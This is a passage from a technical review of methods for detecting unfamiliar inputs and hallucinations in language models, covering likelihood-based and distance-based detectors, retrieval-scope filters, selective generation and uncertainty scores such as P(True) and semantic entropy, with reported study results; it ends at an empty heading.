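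Unfamiliar tasks are often also harder. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested an AI agent on unfamiliar sets of software tools, and the agent completed only about 2% of the tasks. These tasks were much harder than the familiar ones, averaging 12.4 turns with a maximum of 32. Only 27% of the failed runs contained an unsupported parameter or wrong tool choice, the errors the study was trying to catch. Many of the other failures were malformed tool calls or refusals, which are usually easy to notice.

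Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested the link between familiar wording and right answers more directly. They used RedPajama, a family of small open models, and indexed its public training set of 1.3 trillion tokens so they could count how often any short phrase occurred. One of their example questions asks which two authors wrote the Communist Manifesto, "published on Feb 21, 1848". Even the fragment "21, 1848" occurs more than 4,600 times in the training set.

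On general-knowledge questions, the frequency of a question's phrases only weakly predicted whether the 7-billion-parameter model would answer correctly (AUROC about 0.6). On questions about a supplied passage, it didn't predict correctness at all. Very common answers were often wrong, which the researchers attribute to memorised or stock phrases. The model's average log-probability for its own answer predicted correctness better than any of the phrase counts.

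Combining log-probability with phrase counts helped somewhat. On a balanced set of right and wrong answers to TriviaQA questions, the best classifier using log-probability alone was correct 77.6% of the time, and adding phrase counts raised this to 78.1%. The gain was larger on another set of questions, from 64.2% to 73.3%, but results there varied widely between runs. Phrase counts measure wording and can miss whether the training data contained the fact itself. This is a weakness for measuring knowledge, but the density definition also concerns the input's text.

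Most of a model's errors can fall on familiar inputs even if its error rate is much higher on unfamiliar ones. On OODBench, GPT-4o was wrong on 34.9% of the hard OOD questions and 8.1% of the familiar ones. Suppose 500 of a user's 10,000 questions are hard OOD questions and the rest are familiar. The model makes about 174 errors on the OOD questions and 765 on the others, so a perfect OOD detector would remove only 19% of the errors. OOD questions would have to make up about 19% of all questions to account for half the errors.

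Detectors can be nearly perfect when the training distribution is narrow. For the BBC summariser, Hofmann and colleagues' detector averaged an FPR95 of 4.7%, against 27.8% for the best earlier method they tested. Their detector missed 12.9% of articles from a CNN and Daily Mail collection and almost none of the forum posts or chat dialogues. On English–French translation, however, it missed an average of 70% of unfamiliar inputs.

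Li and colleagues argue that some of these misses are unavoidable, because training doesn't push a model to learn features that its task doesn't need. They trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A standard distance score separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of just 0.54, because the classifier's features for dogs and cats largely overlapped. In larger image models, even a second classifier trained on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar images couldn't fully tell them apart in the more difficult sets. Choosing the features that best revealed one unfamiliar set made others harder to detect.

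A language model learns from far more varied data than an image classifier, so its features may well distinguish more kinds of input. But there is no agreed set of familiar inputs for setting the detector's threshold. A better detector also wouldn't help with the obscure birthday, because it would correctly classify the sentence as familiar and not flag it.

OOD methods can also be applied to a model's output. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, treat the choice of each next token as a classification task and adapt OOD scores to it. They report strong accuracy at detecting hallucinations in reasoning tasks, using a single response and no extra training. This supports using OOD techniques to detect hallucinations, but not to filter inputs, because the score depends on what the model is writing.

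Abstaining does little harm when a system has a narrow job. A vaccine chatbot can decline to discuss football and send the user elsewhere. Abstaining does more harm in a general assistant, which people use partly because it can handle requests nobody planned for. In the example above, the perfect detector would also withhold 326 right answers, although random guessing would have produced 250 of them. A filter based on unfamiliarity would refuse people who write in uncommon languages or dialects more often than other users, even when the model understood them.

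### A document collection as the distribution

The argument is strongest for a system that answers from a fixed collection of documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches the collection for passages related to the user's query and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues, 2025) treats a query as OOD if the collection can't support an answer to it. This definition can be applied without knowing what the language model was trained on.

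Their filter converts documents and queries into vectors and keeps only the directions that best describe the collection or best separate queries that belong from those that don't. It then classifies a new query by its position. The boundary depends on labelled examples of queries that don't belong as well as on the documents.

The researchers tested it on 16 subject areas, including COVID-19 vaccines and substance use, with queries from other areas as the out-of-distribution examples. One version classified 93.5% to 97.6% of queries correctly across the four datasets. On posts from 4chan users who had attacked the real vaccine chatbot, the same version was correct 60.7% of the time, and the best version was correct 77.1% of the time.

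They then compared GPT-4o, prompted to act as a filter, with a filter trained on machine-written attacks. The test had 150 rephrased vaccine questions and 150 queries from the 4chan attack.

| Result | Filter | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine questions accepted, of 150 | 134 | 126 |
| 4chan queries blocked, of 150 | 48 | 89 |
| 4chan queries let through, of 150 | 102 | 61 |
| Correct decisions, % | 60.7 | 71.7 |

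The filter let through over two thirds of the queries it was meant to stop, though Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues call the two comparable. The filter's main advantage is speed. Once a query is converted into a vector, this type of filter takes about 26 millionths of a second, compared with 3.2 seconds for a call to GPT-4o, so an operator could run it on every query.

The study also had the system answer every query, and human raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for relevance and correctness. Average relevance was 4.71 for the vaccine questions and 4.37 for the 4chan queries, a statistically significant difference. Average correctness was 4.43 and 4.38, which was not a significant difference. A smaller test on substance use gave a similar result. Relevance clearly dropped, while correctness fell from 4.33 to 4.09, just short of significance. The OOD queries therefore mostly made answers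 less relevant, with little sign of more false statements.

This is only weak evidence that OOD queries don't reduce accuracy. Many of the attacks were not factual questions, and an answer can be medically correct without addressing the query. The researchers had also instructed the language model never to refuse and, in one version of the instructions, to make an educated guess if the documents didn't contain the answer. A system without these instructions might have declined some of the queries even without a filter.

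The definition depends on whether the collection can support an answer, but most of the tests labelled queries by the subject area they came from, which can give a different result. A question about how a vaccine interacts with a rare medicine is on topic and will be close to the other vaccine questions, even if no document mentions the medicine. The filter would probably let it through, and the language model would receive passages about the right vaccine but none about the medicine.

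## Detecting unfamiliar inputs by likelihood and by distance

Many generative models can compute the likelihood of any input, so a low likelihood could be used to flag unfamiliar ones. Christopher Bishop suggested this in 1994 as a safeguard for classifiers. A second model would estimate the density of the training inputs, and the system would refuse to classify any input whose density was too low, which applies the density definition of an OOD input directly. Deep image models, however, often assigned higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. Distances between a model's internal representations have worked better, at least for models with a narrow task.

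### Likelihood ranks house numbers above photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained the image generator Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of things like dogs, horses and trucks. The trained model assigned higher likelihoods to pictures from SVHN, a collection of house numbers, than to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

The usual unit for such comparisons is

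bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / d

where d is the number of values in the image. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. These pictures have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d is 3,072. CIFAR-10 photographs that Glow had not trained on averaged 3.464 bits, and house numbers averaged 2.389. The gap of 1.075 bits adds up to about 3,300 bits per picture, which makes the density of a house number about 10^994 times as high. According to Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, the AUROC for this pair of datasets can fall below 0.1. A detector would do much better by flagging the pictures with the highest likelihood.

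Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with other datasets and with two other types of generator. A model trained on pictures of clothes assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothes, and one trained on celebrities' faces assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to faces. The effect was not symmetrical, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10. Images of a single flat colour received the highest likelihoods. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference, and stopping training early would not have helped, because the gap was present throughout training.

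Glow is a normalizing flow. It converts an image x into an equally long list of numbers z with a reversible function f, and it assumes that z follows a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The likelihood is then

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The last term measures how much f stretches the space around the image. This term was much larger for house numbers, but it does not fully explain their higher likelihoods. House numbers still received higher likelihoods when the researchers trained a version of Glow in which the term is the same for every image.

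For that restricted version, they derived an approximate formula for the gap:

average log p(SVHN) − average log p(CIFAR-10) ≈ (1/2σ²) Σ_c α_c² (V_c,CIFAR − V_c,SVHN)

Here σ² is the variance of z, α_c depends on the network's weights for colour channel c, and V_c is the variance of that channel summed over all pixels. The two datasets have similar average colours, but the house-number images vary less in all three channels. Every term is therefore positive, whatever weights the network learns. The formula also predicts that making a picture greyer raises its likelihood, and greyer pictures did receive higher likelihoods.

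Replacing the flow's prior, the distribution of z, with a log-concave distribution such as the Laplace or logistic would not reverse the sign. The argument doesn't cover heavy-tailed priors, which are not log-concave, or ordinary Glow, in which the stretching varies from image to image.

### The typical set

Another explanation is that high density is the wrong thing to look for. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the density depends only on the distance r from the origin:

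log p(x) = −(3,072/2) log 2π − r²/2

The density of a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is highest at the origin. But a sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 3,072 squared coordinates that each average 1, so its distance is typically close to √3,072, or about 55, and almost always between 53 and 58. The density at the origin is about 10^667 times the density at that typical distance, yet samples practically never land near the origin because the region around it has so little volume. Halving the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions divides its volume by 2^3,072.

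The shell at radius 55 is this distribution's typical set, the region where −log p(x) is close to its average, the entropy H. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues conjectured in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) that image models behave similarly. Their clothing model gave an all-black image the highest density of anything they tested but never generated one, and models trained on CIFAR-10 never generate house numbers.

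They therefore proposed to flag a batch of M inputs if

| (1/M) Σ_m −log p(x_m) − H | > ε

The test catches inputs that are too probable as well as those that are too improbable. The researchers estimated H by averaging over the training images and set ε by repeatedly resampling a held-out set. The test detected the unfamiliar images in several cases where plain likelihood had failed, but for the same pair of datasets, results varied drastically between types of generator.

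The test still reduces each input to one number. In the Gaussian example, a point with one value of 55.4 and 3,071 zeros has the typical density, so it passes, although no real sample looks like it. A larger batch makes the average more precise, but a system deciding whether to answer one person has only one input to test.

The conjecture is disputed. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) cites later work that attributes the high likelihoods to errors in the models' density estimates. If the process behind CIFAR-10 never produces house numbers, a perfect model would give them no density, so their high likelihood must be a mistake. But Le Lan and Dinh showed in 2021, as Kim and Yoon note, that the paradox can arise even with a perfect density model. Both positions can hold, because a perfect model can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones if the two distributions overlap.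 It is hard to establish whether they overlap for photographs, because nobody knows the true density.

### Simple images and the attempts to correct for them

Kim and Yoon use an identity that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem published in 2022. If P is the familiar distribution, Q the unfamiliar one and p_θ the model, then

E_P[log p_θ] − E_Q[log p_θ] = KL(Q‖p_θ) − KL(P‖p_θ) + H(Q) − H(P)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how badly the model fits a distribution, and the entropy, H, measures how varied that distribution is. The left side should be positive, but it is negative if the unfamiliar images are sufficiently less varied than the familiar ones.

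Suppose P and the model are both standard Gaussians, and the values in Q have the same mean but a variance of 0.5. Per value, the misfit to Q contributes 0.097, the misfit to P contributes 0 and the entropy difference contributes −0.347, for a total of −0.25. Over 3,072 values, the average log-likelihood of the unfamiliar data is 768 higher, even though the model fits P perfectly.

Researchers have tried to correct for this advantage of simplicity in several ways. Serrà and colleagues adjusted the score for how small an ordinary image compressor could make each picture. Others compared the model's likelihood with that of a second "background" model, so that whatever raises both likelihoods cancels out. These corrections helped when the unfamiliar images were simpler than the training set. But Kim and Yoon report that likelihood-based scores often get worse for simpler images, more complex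 ones, or both, and they designed their own method to handle both cases.

They began by adding random noise to the house numbers alone, which raises their entropy. The AUROC rose to nearly 1 when the noise's standard deviation reached about 0.01. In practice, no one can tell a detector which images to add noise to, so their method adds more to images that look less like the training set. It measures resemblance with a separate image network trained on a large public collection. The noise has a standard deviation of (1 − λ)α, where λ is the highest similarity between the new image's features and those of any training image, and α is a constant. The flow then computes the likelihood of the noisy image.

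This method put the likelihoods in the expected order on ten pairs of datasets. It worked about as well when the researchers discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise. In that variant, λ is the detector's only source of information about the image, and the likelihood reflects only how much noise the method added. The result supports the entropy explanation, but it also suggests that a measure of distance was detecting the unfamiliar inputs.

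*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) focuses on local dimension, the number of independent directions in which images can vary around a given point. Simple images have fewer directions, so the model can concentrate a little probability in an extremely thin region. If a region has 10^−100 times the probability of another but is ten times thinner in each of 1,000 directions, its density is 10^900 times higher, yet the model would almost never generate an image from it. The proposed detector therefore accepts an input only if its likelihood and local dimension are both above their thresholds. It clearly beat likelihood alone. For diffusion models, however, the estimates of dimension differed greatly from those of established methods. The paper suggests that the detector still works because it relies only on how the estimates rank, not on their exact values.

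Other fixes require more training. One trains several generators and penalises inputs on which their likelihoods disagree. Another shows the model examples of outliers during training, which reduced the house-number problem but requires someone to choose the outliers. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) argues that likelihood ratios, complexity corrections, typicality tests and ensembles all reduce the model's output to one or a few numbers and discard the rest of what it computed. The paper's alternative keeps the likelihoods from every part of the model, but it too judges inputs in batches.

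Better density models won't necessarily solve the problem. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the most accurate model is not the best detector. Suppose familiar values average 0, unfamiliar ones average 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. An accurate model centred on 0 assigns the same likelihood to values equally far above and below 0, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A model centred far to the left assigns lower likelihood to larger values and reaches 0.92. In their experiments with a Gaussian fitted to image features, detection steadily improved as the fit got worse. A diffusion transformer, a much more powerful generator, could fail catastrophically at the same task.

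### Distance from the training data

For the BBC summariser, Ren and colleagues used the model's hidden states to measure how far an article or its summary was from the training data. A hidden state is the long list of numbers a transformer uses to represent a token. The researchers averaged the final-layer hidden states of all the tokens in an article to get a single vector z, and did the same for the generated summary.

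Next, they computed such vectors for 10,000 BBC training articles and fitted a Gaussian to them, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. A new article's score is its Mahalanobis distance:

MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ adjusts for how much the training data vary in each direction. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A deviation of 10 units from the mean adds 1 to the distance if it is in the first feature and 100 if it is in the second.

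Some texts are unusual in ways that have nothing to do with the BBC. The researchers therefore fitted a background Gaussian to documents from C4, a broad collection of web pages, and subtracted the distance to it:

RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z)

If an odd BBC article and a forum post are both 900 from the BBC data, but the article is 1,000 from the background data and the post is 600, subtracting the background distance gives relative distances of −100 for the article and +300 for the post. For summaries, the main Gaussian is fitted to the human-written BBC summaries and the background Gaussian to the model's own summaries of web pages.

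The Mahalanobis distance is also a kind of likelihood, since apart from constants it is the negative log-density of a Gaussian. Subtracting the background distance is the same idea as comparing the likelihoods from two image models. The Gaussian density is much cruder than Glow's, but it describes features the model learned for its task instead of raw pixels.

Ren and colleagues compared these scores with the perplexity of the generated summary. The table gives the AUROC for telling BBC articles from other text. Newsroom contains articles from 38 publishers, and SAMSum contains chat dialogues.

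| Score | CNN/DailyMail | Newsroom | Reddit | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of summary | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Article, distance | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Article, relative distance | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Summary, distance | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Summary, relative distance | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Perplexity did worse than chance on CNN and Daily Mail articles because the model's summaries of them had slightly lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles. This resembles the house-number result, although perplexity here scores the output, while the image models' likelihoods scored the input. Averaging the perplexities of ten summaries, generated with parts of the network randomly switched off, took ten times the computation and raised the AUROC only to 0.497.

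A common failure on these articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted." The model wrote it for both a story about a man who fled from police into a creek and a story about a skull-shaped potato crisp. The model probably assigns this sentence a high probability across unrelated stories, which would explain a low perplexity. The sentence is also unlike a real BBC summary, so its distance can be large. A human reader would notice that it doesn't summarise the article, but the failure would be silent in a program that published summaries automatically and checked only their perplexity.

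### From unfamiliar articles to bad summaries

A score that detects CNN articles doesn't necessarily detect bad summaries. Human raters gave the model's summaries an average of about 3.5 out of 5 on BBC articles, 3.1 on CNN and Daily Mail articles, 2.3 on Reddit posts and 1.9 on chat dialogues. Abstaining on every CNN article would therefore withhold many summaries that were nearly as good as those of BBC articles.

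Ren and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how well each score matched the human ratings. Among pairs of summaries that don't tie, τ is the share that the score and the raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 when they agree on every pair and 0 when the two shares are equal. The table reverses the signs of perplexity and distance, so positive values mean that the score was useful.

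| Score | BBC | CNN/DailyMail | Reddit | SAMSum | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Article, relative distance | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Summary, relative distance | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity and summary distance | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |

Perplexity lost most of its usefulness for ranking summaries as the shift grew. It ordered about 63% of pairs correctly on BBC articles but only 53% on chat dialogues. Each dataset had only 100 rated summaries, so small differences in the table mean little, but the decline is consistent with the automatic quality scores.

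The distance of the article has a τ of 0.336 over all four datasets but close to zero within most of them. It can be used to predict that a chat dialogue is likely to get a worse summary than a news article, but it is nearly useless for picking out the bad summaries of news articles. The distance of the summary does better within the unfamiliar datasets, presumably because it depends on what the model wrote.

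A score that is better at detecting unfamiliar inputs can be worse at predicting output quality. Ren and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to separate the vectors of BBC summaries from those of web-page summaries. It detected CNN and Daily Mail articles with an AUROC of 0.989, against 0.958 for relative distance. But its scores correlated less with the human ratings over all four datasets (τ of 0.213, against 0.385). The classifier gave similar scores to near and far shifts, while the relative distance scores for other news articles fell between those for BBC articles and chat dialogues.

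Perplexity and distance capture different problems, so the researchers combined them. They converted each output's two scores to percentiles and added them. A summary at the 80th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for distance gets 170 out of 200 and is among the first that the system withholds. They call withholding outputs in this way selective generation, after the selective classification described earlier.

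To evaluate it, they plotted the average quality of the remaining outputs against the share withheld. The combined score gave the highest quality at almost every abstention rate. The system withheld summaries of Reddit posts and chat dialogues first, and withheld almost none of the summaries of BBC, CNN and Daily Mail articles until it was withholding more than 30% of all outputs. The area under the curve was 0.458 for perplexity alone, 0.474 for the relative distance of the summary and 0.478 for the two together. A fitted combination that also used the distance of the article reached 0.481. The gains are modest but require almost no extra computation.

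In translation, distance alone was worse than perplexity until the system abstained on about 65% of sentences. Combining the two still helped. Over all the datasets, Kendall's τ between the combined score and translation quality was 0.361, compared with 0.286 for perplexity alone.

### The legal texts

In one of the translation tests, the detectors failed, but users would have welcomed the failure. Ren and colleagues trained an English–French translator on a standard research dataset and tested it on text from other sources. They measured translation quality with BLEURT, an automatic score from 0 to 1 that tracks human judgements fairly well.

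| Source of text | AUROC of input relative distance | Translation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Held out from the training collection | – | 0.674 |
| Law | 0.389 | 0.781 |
| News test set from 2014 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Medicine | 0.840 | 0.643 |
| Film and TV subtitles | 0.969 | 0.552 |
| Koran | 0.957 | 0.491 |

None of the methods detected the legal texts as unfamiliar, yet the translator translated them better than any other test set, including text held out from its own training collection. The researchers attribute the missed detection to familiar wording. Of the distinct words in the legal texts, 48.8% also appeared in a sample of the training data, the highest share for any test set. The experiment labelled texts by source, so the missed detections counted as errors, but the detectors were right for the purpose of deciding which translations to trust.

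The 2014 news set shows the opposite mismatch. Relative distance flagged it fairly well, yet its translations also scored higher on BLEURT than those of the held-out text. They scored slightly lower on BLEU, an older measure based on matching phrases. The other flagged sources in the table did get worse translations, so distance helps predict translation quality for whole collections of text. But a system that perfectly detected unfamiliar sources and withheld their translations would have withheld all the legal ones, which were the best. In the selective-generation test, which also used perplexity, the legal texts were among the last to be withheld.

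### What averaging hides

Averaging all the hidden states into one vector can erase the features that make a text unusual. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with two-token texts whose tokens have two features each. In familiar texts, one token is near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In unfamiliar texts, the tokens are near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Each token in an unfamiliar text is far from any token in the familiar texts, but both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

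Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with attention pooling. The Mahalanobis distance can be written as a sum over directions w_j in the feature space:

MD = Σ_j (w_jᵀ z̄ − w_jᵀ μ)²

where z̄ is the average for the new text. AP-OOD keeps this form, but for each direction it computes a weighted average in which token s gets a weight proportional to exp(β w_jᵀ z_s). Tokens that point strongly in that direction count for more. At β = 0 all tokens count equally, and the method can reproduce the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

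In the two-token example, take w = (1, 1) and β = 1. The familiar tokens score 2 and −2 in this direction, so they get weights of about 0.98 and 0.02, and their weighted average is 1.93. Both unfamiliar tokens score 0, so their average is 0. The squared difference between the two averages is 3.7, compared with 0 under plain averaging.

AP-OOD learns its directions from familiar text alone, without changing the language model. Training makes the distances of familiar texts small, and a penalty stops the directions from shrinking to zero.

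AP-OOD, the detector mentioned earlier, had an average FPR95 of 4.67% for the BBC summariser. The average was 27.84% for Deep SVDD, which learns to enclose familiar data in a small sphere, and 39.69% for the plain Mahalanobis distance. Most of the improvement came from CNN and Daily Mail articles, where the FPR95 was 92.2% for the Mahalanobis distance, 74.2% for Deep SVDD and 12.9% for AP-OOD.

An ablation shows that the pooling is responsible. With the same number of directions but β set to 0, the average rate was 58.6%. It fell to 4.0% at β = 0.25 and rose again to 18.2% at β = 2. Hofmann and colleagues call the method relatively insensitive to β within that range, but a fourfold difference in missed articles would matter to anyone choosing β without examples of future inputs.

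The gain on English–French translation was much smaller, from 77.08% to 70.37%, and the best earlier method there was the perplexity of the output, not a distance. Hofmann and colleagues suggest this is because a sentence has few good translations, so probability spread over many outputs is a sign of trouble. The same spread is normal in summarization, since an article has many good summaries.

That doesn't explain why perplexity did so much worse in the earlier study. On the IT texts, its AUROC was 0.34 for Ren and colleagues and 0.91 for Hofmann and colleagues. Both groups trained the same type of network on the same collection, but for different lengths of time. The usefulness of perplexity evidently depends on details of the individual model, so an operator would have to test it again after retraining.

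Examples from outside the familiar domain help a great deal when that domain is narrow. With 10,000 web documents as outside examples, AP-OOD missed 0.11% of unfamiliar articles on the summarisation task. For translation, 100,000 outside sentences lowered the miss rate to 49.4%, but the detector still missed 96% of the legal texts. These figures measure how well a detector identifies where a text came from. Hofmann and colleagues also caution that success on a few chosen datasets may not carry over to the many untested kinds of unfamiliar input.

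### Decoder-only models

The summariser and translator each have an encoder that reads the input and a separate decoder that writes the output. Most current chatbots have only a decoder, which processes the request and the answer as one continuous text. Hofmann and colleagues tried AP-OOD on Pythia-160M, a very small decoder-only model with a public training set. AP-OOD's average AUROC over five unfamiliar sources was 0.87, against 0.78 for the perplexity of the input and 0.68 for the Mahalanobis distance. But its average FPR95 was 55.8%, only slightly better than the 59.3% for perplexity. It missed 1.5% of the Twitter posts and 91.5% of the company annual reports.

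*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* tests larger decoder-only models, Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. An operator chooses a domain, such as banking, and the method detects requests outside it, which avoids having to define what is familiar to a web-trained model. The method follows how a text's representation changes from layer to layer instead of measuring a distance in one layer.

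At each layer, a sparse autoencoder re-expresses the model's activations as about 16,000 features, most of them zero. Many correspond to recognisable concepts, such as company acquisitions. The method averages the features over the text, drops those that are active in nearly everything, and keeps the ten strongest. From texts inside the domain, it then counts how often feature i in one layer goes with feature j in the next:

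p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α) / (N(i) + αD)

C(i, j) is the number of texts with the pair (i, j), N(i) is the sum of C(i, j) over all j, D is the number of features, and α is a small constant that keeps the probability of unseen pairs above zero. A new text's score is the average of −log p(j | i) over its active pairs and layers, so a text with many unusual transitions gets a high score.

The comparison method was a likelihood ratio, computed as the log-likelihood under the original model minus the log-likelihood under a copy fine-tuned on the domain. The table gives the AUROC of both methods. The AG News row averages four tests, each treating one news category as the domain.

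| Test | Transitions, 2B | Ratio, 2B | Transitions, 9B | Ratio, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts against film reviews | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| AG News, one category against the rest | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| ROSTD, 13 kinds of request | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| SNIPS, 5 kinds of request | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| CLINC150, 150 kinds of request | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

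Transitions clearly beat the likelihood ratio only on AG News, though they don't require fine-tuning the language model. They seem to carry more information than the features alone. In a simpler version of the method that checked which features or pairs had occurred before, pairs from adjacent layers raised the average AUROC from 0.84 to 0.92.

Some of the errors on AG News are debatable. When business news was the domain, the detector accepted stories about quarterly results at Gateway and Intel, which are labeled science and technology in the dataset. When science and technology was the domain, it accepted a business story about Microsoft's messaging software. As with the legal translations, the label is based on where a text came from, which may not match what the operator cares about.

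The method did worst on CLINC150, whose 150 kinds of request range from banking to mechanical instructions. On the 2-billion-parameter model, it let through 83% of the out-of-domain requests at the usual setting. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* attributes this to features that are too coarse, so many different requests activate overlapping sets of them. On the larger model, the method let through 48%. A general-purpose assistant has to accept far more than 150 kinds of request, so the problem would probably be worse there.

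## Measuring uncertainty about the answer

An input detector gives a question about an obscure birthday much the same score whether or not the model has learned the date. Uncertainty estimates are instead based on the model's own probabilities, judgements and alternative answers, so they don't require a definition of familiar input.

### Where the doubt comes from

Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if it comes from missing knowledge, and aleatoric if it comes from the task itself, such as an ambiguous question. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with "Who won the championship in 2024?", which could refer to any sport. When a user asks for an obscure person's birthday, the question is clear and only the fact is missing, so the uncertainty is epistemic. A system should ask the user which championship they mean, but look up the birthday or abstain.

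*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) treats questions with several right answers as a separate case. A model asked to name an animal that lives in the desert may know dozens. It then spreads its probability over many answers, even though the question is clear and the model isn't missing any knowledge. Differences in wording, such as "3 July" and "July 3", spread the probability further.

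### Scoring a single answer

Token probability is the estimate that takes the least computation. The software already computes these probabilities as the model writes, so the score requires no extra generation, though some companies don't give outsiders access to them. Token probabilities mix doubt about facts with doubt about wording, and they can also be misleading when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, averaged the probabilities of the final-answer tokens in a small reasoning model. This score ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72, but it was poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.36. The model had usually committed to an answer during its reasoning and only had to repeat it at the end.

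Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3 models, which can run with or without written reasoning. In the 8-billion-parameter model, answers with a higher log-probability were more likely to be right when reasoning was switched off, but more likely to be wrong when it was switched on.

Another approach is to have the model judge its own answer. In a method called P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, the software shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the logits for the next token. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compute it as

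P(True) = σ(ℓ_True − ℓ_False), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the logits for "True" and "False" are 2 and 0.5, P(True) is σ(2 − 0.5), or about 0.82. Computing it takes one more pass through the model. But a model that has learned a falsehood may also assign it a high P(True).

A user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which takes a few extra tokens and works in any chat window. But the model generates the number like any other text, and in the small models that Pandey and colleagues audited, stated confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

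Larger models can be much better at stating their confidence. Goloburda and colleagues measured how well each estimate worked for deciding which answers to withhold, on a scale where 0 is no better than withholding at random and 1 means that all wrong answers are withheld before any right ones. On questions with one right answer, stated confidence scored 0.855 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.427 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.437 for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. How well the method works also depends on the task. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) asked GPT-4.1 mini for its confidence on 50 competition maths problems, but the software could extract a usable number for only 3 of them.

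### Comparing several answers

Sampling several answers to the same question gives more information than sampling one. The simplest measure is agreement, the share of samples that give the most common answer. Each sample requires a separate generation, and free-text answers also require a way to decide which ones count as the same.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by grouping answers by meaning:

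1. The software samples ten answers to the question.
2. A language model checks whether each answer implies another in the context of the question, and vice versa. If both hold, the two answers go in the same group.
3. The software estimates the probability P(c) of each group c and computes the entropy.

SE = −Σ_c P(c) ln P(c)

The standard version estimates P(c) from the token probabilities of the answers in the group. A "discrete" version counts the answers instead, so it also works when token probabilities are unavailable, and it performs about as well.

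Suppose that five of ten answers give a birthday of 3 July, three give 12 May and two give 30 October. The discrete semantic entropy is

SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If all ten answers give 3 July, they form one group with probability 1, and the entropy is 0 however they are phrased. If entropy were computed over exact wordings instead, ten differently worded answers would have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, even if they all gave the same date.

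Each new answer needs to be compared with only one member of each existing group. Grouping ten answers therefore takes 18 checks if they all mean the same thing and up to 90 if they all differ, in addition to generating the answers.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions and six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Averaged over the 30 combinations, it predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for P(True). The models are now old, and P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller today.

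The grouping step can introduce errors. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software put these in separate groups and flagged a right answer as unreliable. Longer texts need more steps. For biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split each text into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. This worked better than asking the model directly whether a claim was true, but it multiplies the computation by the number of claims and questions.

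### When the model repeats its error

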